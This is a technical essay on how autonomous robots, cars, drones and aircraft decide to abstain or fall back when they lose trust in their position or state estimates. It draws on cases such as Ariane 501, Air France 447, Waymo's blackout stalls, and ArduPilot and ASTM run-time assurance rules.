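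Hendrickx and colleagues say that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its probabilities from data. They prefer Tortorella's 2000 method, which sets the threshold from measured results. Engineers treat the reported confidence as a score and run the system on cases with known answers. They count the errors and abstentions at each threshold, then choose the one with the lowest total loss. The score doesn't have to be a true probability, as long as it ranks cases correctly by risk. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to guarantee a limit on the error rate.

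Both approaches need test cases that resemble the conditions the system will meet, and those cases are unlikely to include a disturbance that nobody anticipated. Researchers therefore distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs that fit more than one answer, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike the training data. A robot between identical shelf posts has an ambiguous position, while one in a smoke-filled aisle may be in a situation its designers never tested. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a simple combination in which the system abstains if either test rejects the input.

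Some doubt about $p$ will remain, and how a system should treat it depends on how much harm acting or abstaining could cause. With a threshold of 0.001, engineers need strong evidence that harmful errors are rare before they let the system act. If abstaining would almost certainly destroy the vehicle, they should let the system discard the estimate only when they have strong evidence that it is wrong.

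### Abstaining too often

A system can avoid every error by never acting. Hendrickx and colleagues consider an accurate system that rarely answers to be as inadequate as one that nearly always answers but is often wrong. With a threshold of 0.001 and no other way to find its position, the corridor robot would stop after 7.6 m on every trip and never reach the far end.

Chow's rule allows this because it assigns the same cost of 10 to every stop. In practice, the cost of a stop depends on how often the robot stops. An occasional stop delays one order, but a robot that stops on every trip delivers nothing, and the warehouse staff may turn its monitor off. Hendrickx and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of rejection may vary, although most research treats it as constant.

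Designers could also use abstention to excuse a weak estimator. If a team reports errors only for the trips on which the robot used its position, it can lower the reported error by making the robot abstain on every difficult trip. The training method can have a similar effect. Hendrickx and colleagues list as an advantage that a predictor trained together with its reject rule can ignore examples it will reject. This may make the predictor more accurate on the remaining examples, but it won't help a robot navigate the places where it struggles.

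Engineers can counter this by setting a minimum coverage and then minimising risk, which Franc and colleagues call the *bounded-coverage model*. If the corridor robot had to complete 95% of its trips, a team could not meet the requirement by stopping it at 7.6 m. The team would have to improve the position estimate, perhaps by placing five accurately surveyed markers 7.6 m apart, where the robot could reset its odometry error. The team should also publish the estimator's errors on the trips where the robot abstained, to show whether the estimator itself was improving.

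### Ariane 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows that abstaining can be unsafe. On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its engine ignition sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that both of the rocket's inertial reference units had shut down, although their hardware was working.

These units calculated the rocket's attitude and velocity from gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active and the other was on standby, so the main computer could switch to the other if the active one failed. Both units had identical hardware and software.

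Part of that software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. Its results had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this extra running time allowed controllers to restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so the two rockets could share software.

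The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error when converted this way, but they protected only four, to limit the processor's workload to 80%. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that these either had physical limits or had a large safety margin. That assumption had worked for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

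About 36.7 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the value became too large in the standby unit. The specification required any unit that had a software exception to report the failure, save the details in memory and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error* recounts that the main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had already stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit had sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, aerodynamic forces pulled off the boosters, and the self-destruct system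 fired.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The overflow was in a value that the rocket no longer needed, and the inertial units could have kept sending their best estimates of attitude. Restarting them in flight was not feasible because they could not easily recalculate the attitude after a shutdown. The third recommendation in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* was not to allow any sensor to stop sending best-effort data. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to change the units' fault handling so that they would not shut down their processors.

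### Why shutting down had seemed safe

The Inquiry Board attributed the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Under that assumption, Chow's rule supports shutting down. Suppose we assign a loss of 10,000 to losing the rocket, and the standby unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at the same time as the active one. Shutting down the active unit then has an expected loss of only 10, so even a small suspicion of bad data justifies it. But if both units share a software fault, the chance of a double failure is close to 1. The expected loss from shutting down rises to about 10,000, so the active unit should keep running however doubtful its data.

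Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the inquiry board had wrongly blamed software engineering for a failure of system engineering. In his account, the programmers' conversion met the specification they received, but nobody had given them the range of horizontal velocities for Ariane 5. The rocket would have failed in the same way if the conversion had been built into a chip. Le Lann puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs (about $370 million) and a year's delay.

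Le Lann also identified two unstated assumptions about the inertial units: that at most one would fail, and that a failed unit would stop sending data. Both were false, because the design fault affected both units and the active one sent diagnostic data that the main computer was not designed to recognise. Le Lann wanted the main computer to handle error messages separately from flight data and to check what it received. Designers who use identical backup units should also prove that the design is free of faults or, if they cannot, use units of different designs.

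The two accounts agree more than Le Lann suggests. The Board also criticised the specification, including its omission of Ariane 5's trajectory, and said that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. But Le Lann was right to object to the Board calling two identical units "considerable redundancy", since a third or fourth copy would have failed in the same way. The proposed input checks could have stopped the main computer from steering by a diagnostic message, but the rocket would still have had no attitude data.

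### Withholding data and declining to act

When a component withholds its data, the rest of the vehicle cannot use it. Ariane's inertial units had no information about what else the rocket could steer by, so they could not assess the consequences of shutting down. A vehicle's main computer is better placed to assess them because it can take account of the other sensors, the available fallbacks and the current stage of the journey. It can also set aside an estimate it has received and return to it if the alternatives get worse.

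Sending best-effort data without a clear warning can cause an accident like the Royal Majesty's. The ship's GPS receiver kept sending the best positions it could calculate, and the autopilot treated them as GPS positions. As a middle course, the component can send its best estimate with a *validity flag*, which indicates whether the data is fit for normal use.

The Royal Majesty's receiver, made by Raytheon, had such a flag, which marked positions as invalid during dead reckoning. The autopilot did not check the flag, because its maker, STN Atlas, expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions. The industry's data standard had no separate code for dead reckoning, so the receiver labelled its data as GPS even during dead reckoning.

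The warnings to the crew were also inadequate. The receiver's alarm sounded for one second, and its screen showed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" in very small characters. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and the installer had not connected the loud external alarm. The NTSB therefore recommended an explicit signal for dead reckoning and alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also blamed the officers, who had relied too much on the automation and missed several signs that the ship was off course.

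The receiving software must also respond to a flag correctly. Schiaparelli's software did not do so when the inertial unit raised its saturation flag. To make a system safer with a flag, engineers have to specify what the software should do with the estimate while the flag is set.

A flag does not help if the sender has not detected the fault. In May 2022 the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 m of grounding in the Great Barrier Reef after one of its three GPS units began sending wrong positions, probably because of an antenna fault. Neither the pilot nor the crew knew about the error, according to *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. After the Royal Majesty accident, a second NTSB letter, *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to STN Atlas, recommended comparing independent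 receivers and alerting the crew to changes in their accuracy. The NTSB thought an alarm for disagreement between GPS and Loran-C might have prevented the accident.

A valid-or-invalid flag also forces one threshold on every user of the data. If an estimate has a 1% chance of causing harm, a robot that can stop safely with a loss of 10 should reject it, while a vehicle in live traffic, where stopping means a loss of 1,000, should use it. The component can serve both by sending an error bound and the reason for any warning along with the estimate. With this design, Ariane's main computer would have received two attitude estimates, each with a warning about an alignment routine that no longer mattered. It had no other source of attitude data, so it should have continued to steer by those estimates.

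## What should the system do once it no longer trusts its state?

A system that stops trusting its position rarely loses its whole state. The corridor robot may not know how far it has travelled, but its laser still measures the distance to both side walls. A useful fallback relies only on the parts of the state that the fault has left intact. These are the common ones, roughly from least to most drastic:

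| Fallback | What it still needs |
|---|---|
| Another estimator | A second estimate that does not share the fault |
| Dead reckoning for a limited distance | A good starting position, speed and heading |
| Slower motion | Speed and the distance to nearby obstacles |
| Holding position | On the ground, working brakes; in the air, position or velocity |
| Landing | Attitude and height, and preferably sideways velocity |
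| Stopping a car | Speed, and usually position within the lane |
| Handing over to a person | Someone who is ready and knows what has failed |

### Switching to another estimator

A robot can carry on with its task if it has a second working estimate of its state. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a ground robot that does this in smoky tunnels. Smoke absorbs and scatters laser light but affects radar much less. The robot runs two estimators at once, one using a laser scanner and the other radar, each combined with inertial sensors. It normally uses the laser estimate.

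Its trust monitor calculates twelve numbers for each laser scan, including the number of returns, how densely they fill the space, their brightness, and the distance between the laser and radar positions. An autoencoder trained on a smoke-free drive then computes a reconstruction error for each sequence of 100 scans. The robot switches to radar when the average of the last 50 errors exceeds the 99th percentile of errors on healthy data. Because the autoencoder updates its score only when a scan arrives, the robot also switches if the newest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old.

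Mukherjee and colleagues drove the robot along two routes, once in clear air and once in dense smoke on each. In clear air it kept using the laser. On the first smoky route it switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the scans stopped. The laser estimate then went badly wrong, with a root-mean-square distance of about 18 km from the robot's chosen position. On the second route the robot switched after about 35 seconds, and the scans stopped at about 90 seconds.

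These runs show that the monitor can detect smoke, but not how accurate the robot's position estimate was. The tunnels had no independent ground truth, so Mukherjee and colleagues used the laser estimate as the reference in clear air and the radar estimate in smoke. On the first smoky route, the chosen position differed from the radar position by 1.11 m. The two were the same after the switch to radar, so the whole difference must come from the first 28% of the run. During that time the laser and radar positions were typically about 2.1 m apart, compared with 6.5 cm in clear air. Either the robot relied on the laser for too long or the radar was wrong, and either would be serious for a robot with a 0.5 m limit.

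The delay comes partly from the design. The scanner delivers five scans a second, so the autoencoder's window covers 20 seconds and the average covers another 10. The delay also depends on the choice of features. Without the six numbers that describe how the returns fill the space, the robot switched at 125 seconds, only 5 seconds before the scans stopped. Other versions switched between 74 and 80 seconds. Differences of a second or two probably mean little, because turning off the rule about old scans made the robot switch 1.3 seconds sooner, and removing one of two triggers should never make it switch sooner.

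The published rule switches by replacing one position estimate with the other, so the robot's estimated position can jump by metres while it is driving. The rule also switches back to the laser as soon as the scans look normal, even if the laser's position estimate is kilometres off by then. This is one reason to latch a failsafe.

### Dead reckoning and slower motion

Without a second estimator, a machine can use dead reckoning from its last trusted position, as the Royal Majesty did with no limit on distance. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the corridor robot could do so for 7.6 m if its starting position were known exactly, or 5.7 m if that position had a standard deviation of 10 cm.

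The time taken to notice the fault also counts. If the robot's radio fixes went wrong four seconds before the alarm, the robot has to start from its estimate before the fault and add the 4 m it has driven since, so it has only 1.7 m left. If slipping wheels caused the alarm, it cannot use wheel odometry.

Dead reckoning mainly gives a car time to stop. In *A Fail-Safe Decision Architecture for CCAM Applications*, Rodríguez-Arozamena, Matute and colleagues (2026) describe a backup estimator for cars that lose satellite positioning. It combines a model of the car's motion with inertial readings, landmarks, messages from other vehicles and whatever satellite signal remains. They consider it reliable enough for several seconds of safe driving. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² needs 3.5 seconds and 24 m to stop, so several seconds would allow a stop but not a long search for somewhere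 to park.

The chapter's design continuously calculates an emergency path, so that one is ready when the car needs it. In fail-safe mode, the car may drive on briefly to a better stopping place. A separate mode stops the car if there is a total failure. The chapter describes the architecture but reports no road tests of it.

Slowing down does not make dead reckoning more accurate. Wheel odometry errors grow with distance, so the corridor robot is just as uncertain after 10 m at 0.2 m/s as at 1 m/s. Inertial errors grow with time, so covering the same distance more slowly makes them worse.

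Slowing down shortens the robot's stopping distance. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s but only 2 cm from 0.2 m/s. It can then creep forward, using its laser to avoid obstacles, until it detects the end wall and can determine its forward position again. This is safe if the only danger is hitting something the laser can detect. It would not protect a robot that knows about a stairwell or a forbidden area only from its map.

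### Holding position and landing

A wheeled robot can brake and stay put without a position estimate, but a drone can't hold its position without one. Wind pushes the drone sideways, and even in still air a small error in its attitude estimate makes it accelerate. A drone that is tilted by 1° when its estimate is level accelerates at about 0.17 m/s². After 10 seconds, ignoring air resistance, it would be moving at 1.7 m/s and would have drifted 8.6 m.

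If the drone still has a good velocity estimate, for example from a downward-facing camera, it can cancel most of that motion and drift only slowly. If it has lost its velocity estimate too, it may still be able to descend, using attitude to stay roughly level and height to control its descent. But it cannot choose where it lands or remove its sideways speed. The drone in the example, descending from 10 m at 1 m/s, would touch down moving sideways at 1.7 m/s, which could tip it over.

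Descending at 2 m/s would reduce the drift to about 2 m and the sideways speed to about 0.9 m/s, but the drone would hit the ground harder unless it slowed before touchdown. Landing at once is therefore better than trying to hover first, if the ground below is clear. Without a usable attitude estimate, the drone cannot even make a controlled descent, and the remaining options are to deploy a parachute or cut the motors.

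### Stopping a car

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A fully automated vehicle must carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre* to reach this state when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or when a failure prevents it from driving. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure. It must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road.

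The regulation's performance requirements set no limit for position error, but the vehicle has to assess whether it can still drive. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how uncertain a position can be before the vehicle stops.

A system usually needs to know more about its state to reach a safer stopping place. The ISO standard *Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) covers the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A straight stop needs little more than brakes, but it can be dangerous at speed. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h takes 9 seconds and 163 m to stop. Over that distance, a heading error of just over a quarter of a degree would carry it 0.75 m sideways, all the room that Reid and colleagues allowed on each side of a car in a straight motorway lane.

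A car must locate its lane to stay in it, and to reach the hard shoulder it must also detect traffic approaching from behind. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples of how a vehicle might respond to a fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser might halt immediately.

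*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h but still have a driver. If an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings, prevents the system from continuing, the system must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, or the system or vehicle has a severe failure, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during that manoeuvre. It should normally wait three seconds before changing lanes, and may do so only if that reduces the risk. A car that has lost its position in the lane may therefore have to stop where it is.

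*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which applies to cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, deals with position errors directly. A temporary localisation error can make a car appear to have left its permitted area. If the system then confirms that the car is still inside, the error is not a reason for a minimal risk condition and the car may continue. This avoids unnecessary stops, but the clause sets no time limit for the confirmation, and a car at 30 km/h travels 17 m in two seconds.

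### The new UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, with support from China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the two parallel texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

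Neither regulation took effect immediately. Countries have to apply the global technical regulation through their own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 falls under a different treaty. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to that treaty's members on 30 July, and it will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. That period was still running in early December 2026. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

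The drafts replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

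This flexibility fits the new rules, which rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. But *ADS* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, notes that the draft does not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or define an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stopped in front of a fire engine might therefore never be reported as a failed fallback. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes guidance that vehicles leaving their operating conditions must at least aim to stop somewhere safe.

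### What stopping has cost

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

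The cause was not lost position. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car without a connection cannot get remote help. Waymo's explanation is plausible but hard to check, because at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

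A fallback that depends on remote help can work well for one car but fail for a fleet. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes, which makes 150 requests a minute, and the staff can answer only 100. After 20 minutes, 1,000 requests are unanswered, and a car making a new request will wait ten minutes. Waiting cars can also block cars that have already received an answer. In pictures of the power cut, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed robotaxis blocking one another (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*).

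Smith argues that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for where and how a vehicle stops. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must handle its own fallback, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

The EU's rules partly address this problem by allowing a remote operator to ask a vehicle that has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, a car could clear a 20 m junction in 12 seconds. But it would still need a connection and a free operator, and there weren't enough of either in San Francisco.

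In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the company was expanding to 15 US cities and that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script to handle. This too suggests that the cars had trouble deciding what to do, not that they had lost their position. The stoppages are still relevant to localisation, because a stopped car can block an ambulance whatever made it stop. Jammed satellite signals or an error in a shared map could make a whole fleet abstain at once, as the power cut did. An estimate based on stopping one car would then be far too low a measure of the harm that Chow's rule compares with the risk of driving on.

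### Handing over to a person

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

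The aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings but still had reliable attitude readings. Airbus had a procedure for this fault, in which the pilots fly at set values of pitch and engine thrust until they have a reliable speed again. The two co-pilots did not apply it. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the icing had corrupted the speed readings for only about a minute.

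In the BEA's explanation, the co-pilots had no training in manual flying or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and the cockpit displays did not clearly show that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent. The pilots could see that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had to work out why while flying an aircraft that had suddenly become harder to control. Other crews had kept control after similar faults, so the handover could have worked, but it depended on two surprised pilots making the right diagnosis within seconds.

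An automatic fallback that held pitch and thrust steady for a minute could have kept the aircraft stable and given the crew of flight 447 more time to find the procedure. It would have required only attitude and engine data, which the aircraft still had, though it would not have been safe indefinitely, particularly in turbulence. UN Regulation 157 gives cars some similar protection, since the car stops if the driver doesn't respond. It offers less protection when a driver responds at once but does the wrong thing, as the pilot of flight 447 did.

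The stall warning added to the confusion because it had its own abstention rule. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and silenced the warning. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below that limit. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning returned. A crew could easily have taken the silence to mean that the stall was over. An "angle unknown" message would have shown them that the system had stopped checking for a stall.

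## How is an abstention rule written so that it can be checked?

A complete abstention rule must specify a quantity to monitor, a threshold, a *persistence time* (how long the reading must stay past the threshold before the system reacts), a deadline and a response. It must also explicitly cover invalid data. The stall warning on flight 447 had an exact threshold, but it went silent when the angle reading was invalid, just as it would for a safe reading.

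"Stop if localisation is poor" specifies the response but not what counts as poor or how quickly the robot must stop, so testers can disagree about whether a robot followed the rule. Suppose the corridor robot's protection level is 0.6 m, its actual error is 0.3 m, and it stops two seconds later. One tester could pass the robot because its error never exceeded 0.5 m, while another could fail it because the protection level was too high and the robot took too long to stop.

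### A rule for the corridor robot

Suppose the robot starts from an exactly known position and may exceed its 0.5 m limit with a probability of only 10⁻⁸. Its protection level is then 5.73 × 2%, or about 11.5%, of the distance it has travelled. The robot takes 0.2 s to react, during which it travels 0.2 m, and braking from 1 m/s at 1 m/s² takes another 0.5 m. Over those 0.7 m the protection level grows by 8 cm, so the rule must trigger at

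$$0.5 - 0.115 \times 0.7 \approx 0.42 \text{ m}$$

The robot reaches this value after 3.7 m and comes to rest after 4.4 m, just as the protection level reaches 0.5 m. The complete rule is:

| Part | Corridor robot |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Protection level along the corridor, at a risk of 10⁻⁸ |
| Threshold | 0.42 m |
| Persistence time | None |
| Deadline | Brakes on within 0.1 s of the trigger, robot at rest within 1.1 s |
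| Response | Brake at 1 m/s² |
| Bad data | A value that is more than 0.1 s old, negative or not a number also triggers the stop |

The protection level grows smoothly, so this rule needs no persistence time. A noisier quantity, such as NIS, would need one. A healthy filter's NIS exceeds its 95% limit on 5% of readings, which at ten readings a second means a false trigger about every two seconds. If the readings are independent, requiring three in a row reduces this to about one every 14 minutes. But the robot keeps moving while it waits, so a persistence time of one second would lower the corridor rule's threshold to 0.31 m, and the robot would have to start reacting after 2.7 m.

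The limit on old data takes up half of the 0.2 s reaction time. In the worst case, the protection level passes 0.42 m just after the monitor has received a value. Within 0.1 s the monitor either receives a higher value or detects that none has arrived, which leaves 0.1 s to apply the brakes. If the rule allowed gaps of 0.5 s, the threshold would have to drop to 0.37 m.

A rule that looks correct can fail when it receives an invalid value. When a calculation fails, software often produces a value called NaN, "not a number". In most programming languages, "NaN ≥ 0.42" is false, so a program that stops the robot when the protection level is at least 0.42 m would let it drive on when the level is NaN. It is safer to let the robot drive only while the protection level is valid and below 0.42 m. The program also needs to reject negative values, because they are below 0.42 m too.

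### The rule in temporal logic

Engineers can write such a rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for what must be true at different times:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((PL \ge 0.42 \;\lor\; \lnot\, valid) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,1.1]}\; stopped\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}$ | "Globally": what follows must hold at every moment of the run |
| $PL \ge 0.42$ | The latest protection level is at least 0.42 m |
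| $\lor$ | Or |
| $\lnot\, valid$ | The latest value is not valid, as the table above defines it |
| $\rightarrow$ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[0,\,1.1]}$ | "Finally": what follows must become true at some point in the next 1.1 s |
| $stopped$ | The robot is at rest |

A program can check this formula against the log of any run without knowing the robot's true position. If the protection level reaches 0.42 m at 12.0 s and the robot doesn't come to rest by 13.1 s, the run fails. Testers can also feed the monitor each kind of bad data in turn and check that the robot stops.

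A robot that never moves satisfies the formula too. The specification therefore needs a second requirement, that the monitor starts a stop only when one of the triggers is present. Neither requirement tests whether the protection level is correct. To test that, engineers can use an independent reference for the true error $e$ and check how often a run violates

$$\mathbf{G}\,(moving \rightarrow |e| \le 0.5)$$

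### ArduPilot's failsafe

ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and ground vehicles, uses an *extended Kalman filter* (EKF) as its estimator, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear relationships. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes an abstention rule for ground vehicles. The failsafe runs only while the vehicle is armed, and it triggers when any two of three "variances" (compass, position and velocity) are above the threshold FS_EKF_THRESH for one second.

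The filter calculates these "variances" by comparing sensors, and they run from 0 (very trustworthy) to 1 (very untrustworthy). For example, the position variance rises if the GPS position jumps but the accelerometers show no sudden acceleration. Despite their name, they are therefore scaled innovations rather than entries in the filter's covariance.

Users can set the threshold as low as 0.6 for a quicker response, but the vehicle may then stop unnecessarily in hard turns or on rough ground. With a threshold between 0.8 and 1.0, it stops less often but travels further off course when its position really is bad. Setting the threshold to zero turns the failsafe off. A second parameter, FS_EKF_ACTION, sets the response in driving or flying modes that need a position:

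| FS_EKF_ACTION | Ground vehicle | Multicopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Failsafe off | Report only |
| 1 (default) | Stop | Land |
| 2 | Report only | Hold altitude |
| 3 | Not used | Land, even in a manual mode |

The same setting number can mean different things on different vehicles, so a team that copied the setting 2 from a multicopter to a ground vehicle would replace an active response with a message. In manual modes, the default setting lets the operator continue but blocks switching to any mode that needs a position until the failure clears.

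ArduPilot also publishes the log of a real multicopter failsafe with a threshold of 0.8. Interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, made the GPS report wrong positions and velocities. The drone switched to landing soon after both numbers passed the threshold.

Because the rule relies on innovations, it would probably miss a slow GPS drift. It could also miss a sudden error in a single quantity. Suppose the GPS position jumps by 30 m while its velocity stays correct. The position number rises, but the other two can remain low, in which case the failsafe doesn't trigger. The filter initially rejects the new positions. If the jump persists, usually for about seven seconds, the filter resets its estimate to the GPS position, which is 30 m off. The position number then falls because the estimate matches the GPS again.

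With $\theta$ as the threshold and $d$ as the time allowed for the response, the documented rule for a ground vehicle in an automatic mode would be

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,1]}\,(\text{at least two numbers} > \theta) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[1,\,1+d]}\; hold\big)$$

The inner $\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,1]}$ requires the condition to hold throughout one second. Writing the rule this way shows that the documentation gives no value for $d$. It also doesn't specify whether the same two numbers must stay high for the whole second, or whether position and compass could replace position and velocity halfway through.

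The documented trigger is also incomplete. *Question about the EKF's flags*, a post on ArduPilot's forum, describes a simulated GPS failure in which the failsafe activated although none of the displayed variances had changed. Instead, two status flags had switched off, one for horizontal velocity and one for absolute horizontal position. The poster found the explanation only by reading the source code. This trigger makes sense, because a GPS that sends no data produces no innovations to compare. But a tester working from the documentation would have recorded a correct response as a false alarm.

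The response can depend on how the vehicle is moving. On aeroplanes, ArduPilot handles a bad EKF solution in normal flight by switching to another attitude estimator. The failsafe applies only to aircraft that can also hover, and only in hovering modes that need a position.

A vehicle with several failsafes also needs a rule for choosing between their responses. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the open-source autopilot takes the more severe action when several failsafes trigger at once. For example, if one is set to return the vehicle home and another to land it, the vehicle lands. Users can test combinations of failsafes in a simulator.

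### A simple monitor for a complex system

The corridor monitor only compares a protection level and its age with fixed limits, so engineers can test every branch of its code and may be able to prove it correct. An estimator that matches thousands of laser points to a map is too complex to test exhaustively.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this approach to the *simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. It combines a high-performance controller that is hard to verify with a simpler, more reliable one that takes over when necessary. Engineers later called the wider approach *run-time assurance* because it limits a system's behaviour during operation rather than relying only on design checks.

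The standards organisation ASTM set out requirements for aircraft in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21. The design has four trusted parts around the complex function:

| Part | Job | In the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before other trusted parts use it | Rejects old, negative and NaN values |
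| Safety monitor | Decides when the complex function must give way | Compares the protection level with 0.42 m |
| Switch | Selects which function controls the vehicle | Passes control to the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle safe | Brakes to a stop |

The standard separates the bounds that the system must never cross from the threshold that triggers a recovery. In the corridor, the bound is 0.5 m and the threshold is 0.42 m. Designers must account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. They should also specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching back and forth, which is one purpose of a latch.

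Run-time assurance works only where the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM writes this as

$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M$$

where $D_M$ is the set of conditions the monitors cover, $D_{RF}$ is the set the recovery functions cover, and $\cap$ means the conditions in both. The standard requires designers to use the system only within this overlap. Ingenuity's last flight was probably outside it, because a monitor could have detected the problem but the helicopter had no reliable recovery.

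The monitor must also be as trustworthy as the complex function would have to be without it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a function needs the highest design assurance level, the trusted parts around it need that level too. Keeping those parts simple makes this practical. The standard also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

### NASA's Safeguard

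NASA built Safeguard, a separate unit that keeps a drone inside its permitted area. In most commercial drones, the software for this job shares the autopilot's sensors, processor and operating system, so an autopilot failure can disable that software too. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues explain in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that Safeguard carries its own GPS, inertial sensors and altimeter.

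Safeguard continuously calculates $\varepsilon$, the furthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. When the drone comes within $\rho\varepsilon$ of the boundary, where $\rho$ is greater than 1, Safeguard sends a warning so that the pilot or autopilot can turn back. If the drone comes within $\varepsilon$, Safeguard sends a termination signal, which can cut the motors, deploy a parachute or start a landing, depending on what is below. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 40 m and $\rho$ is 1.5, the warning comes at 60 m and the termination signal at 40 m.

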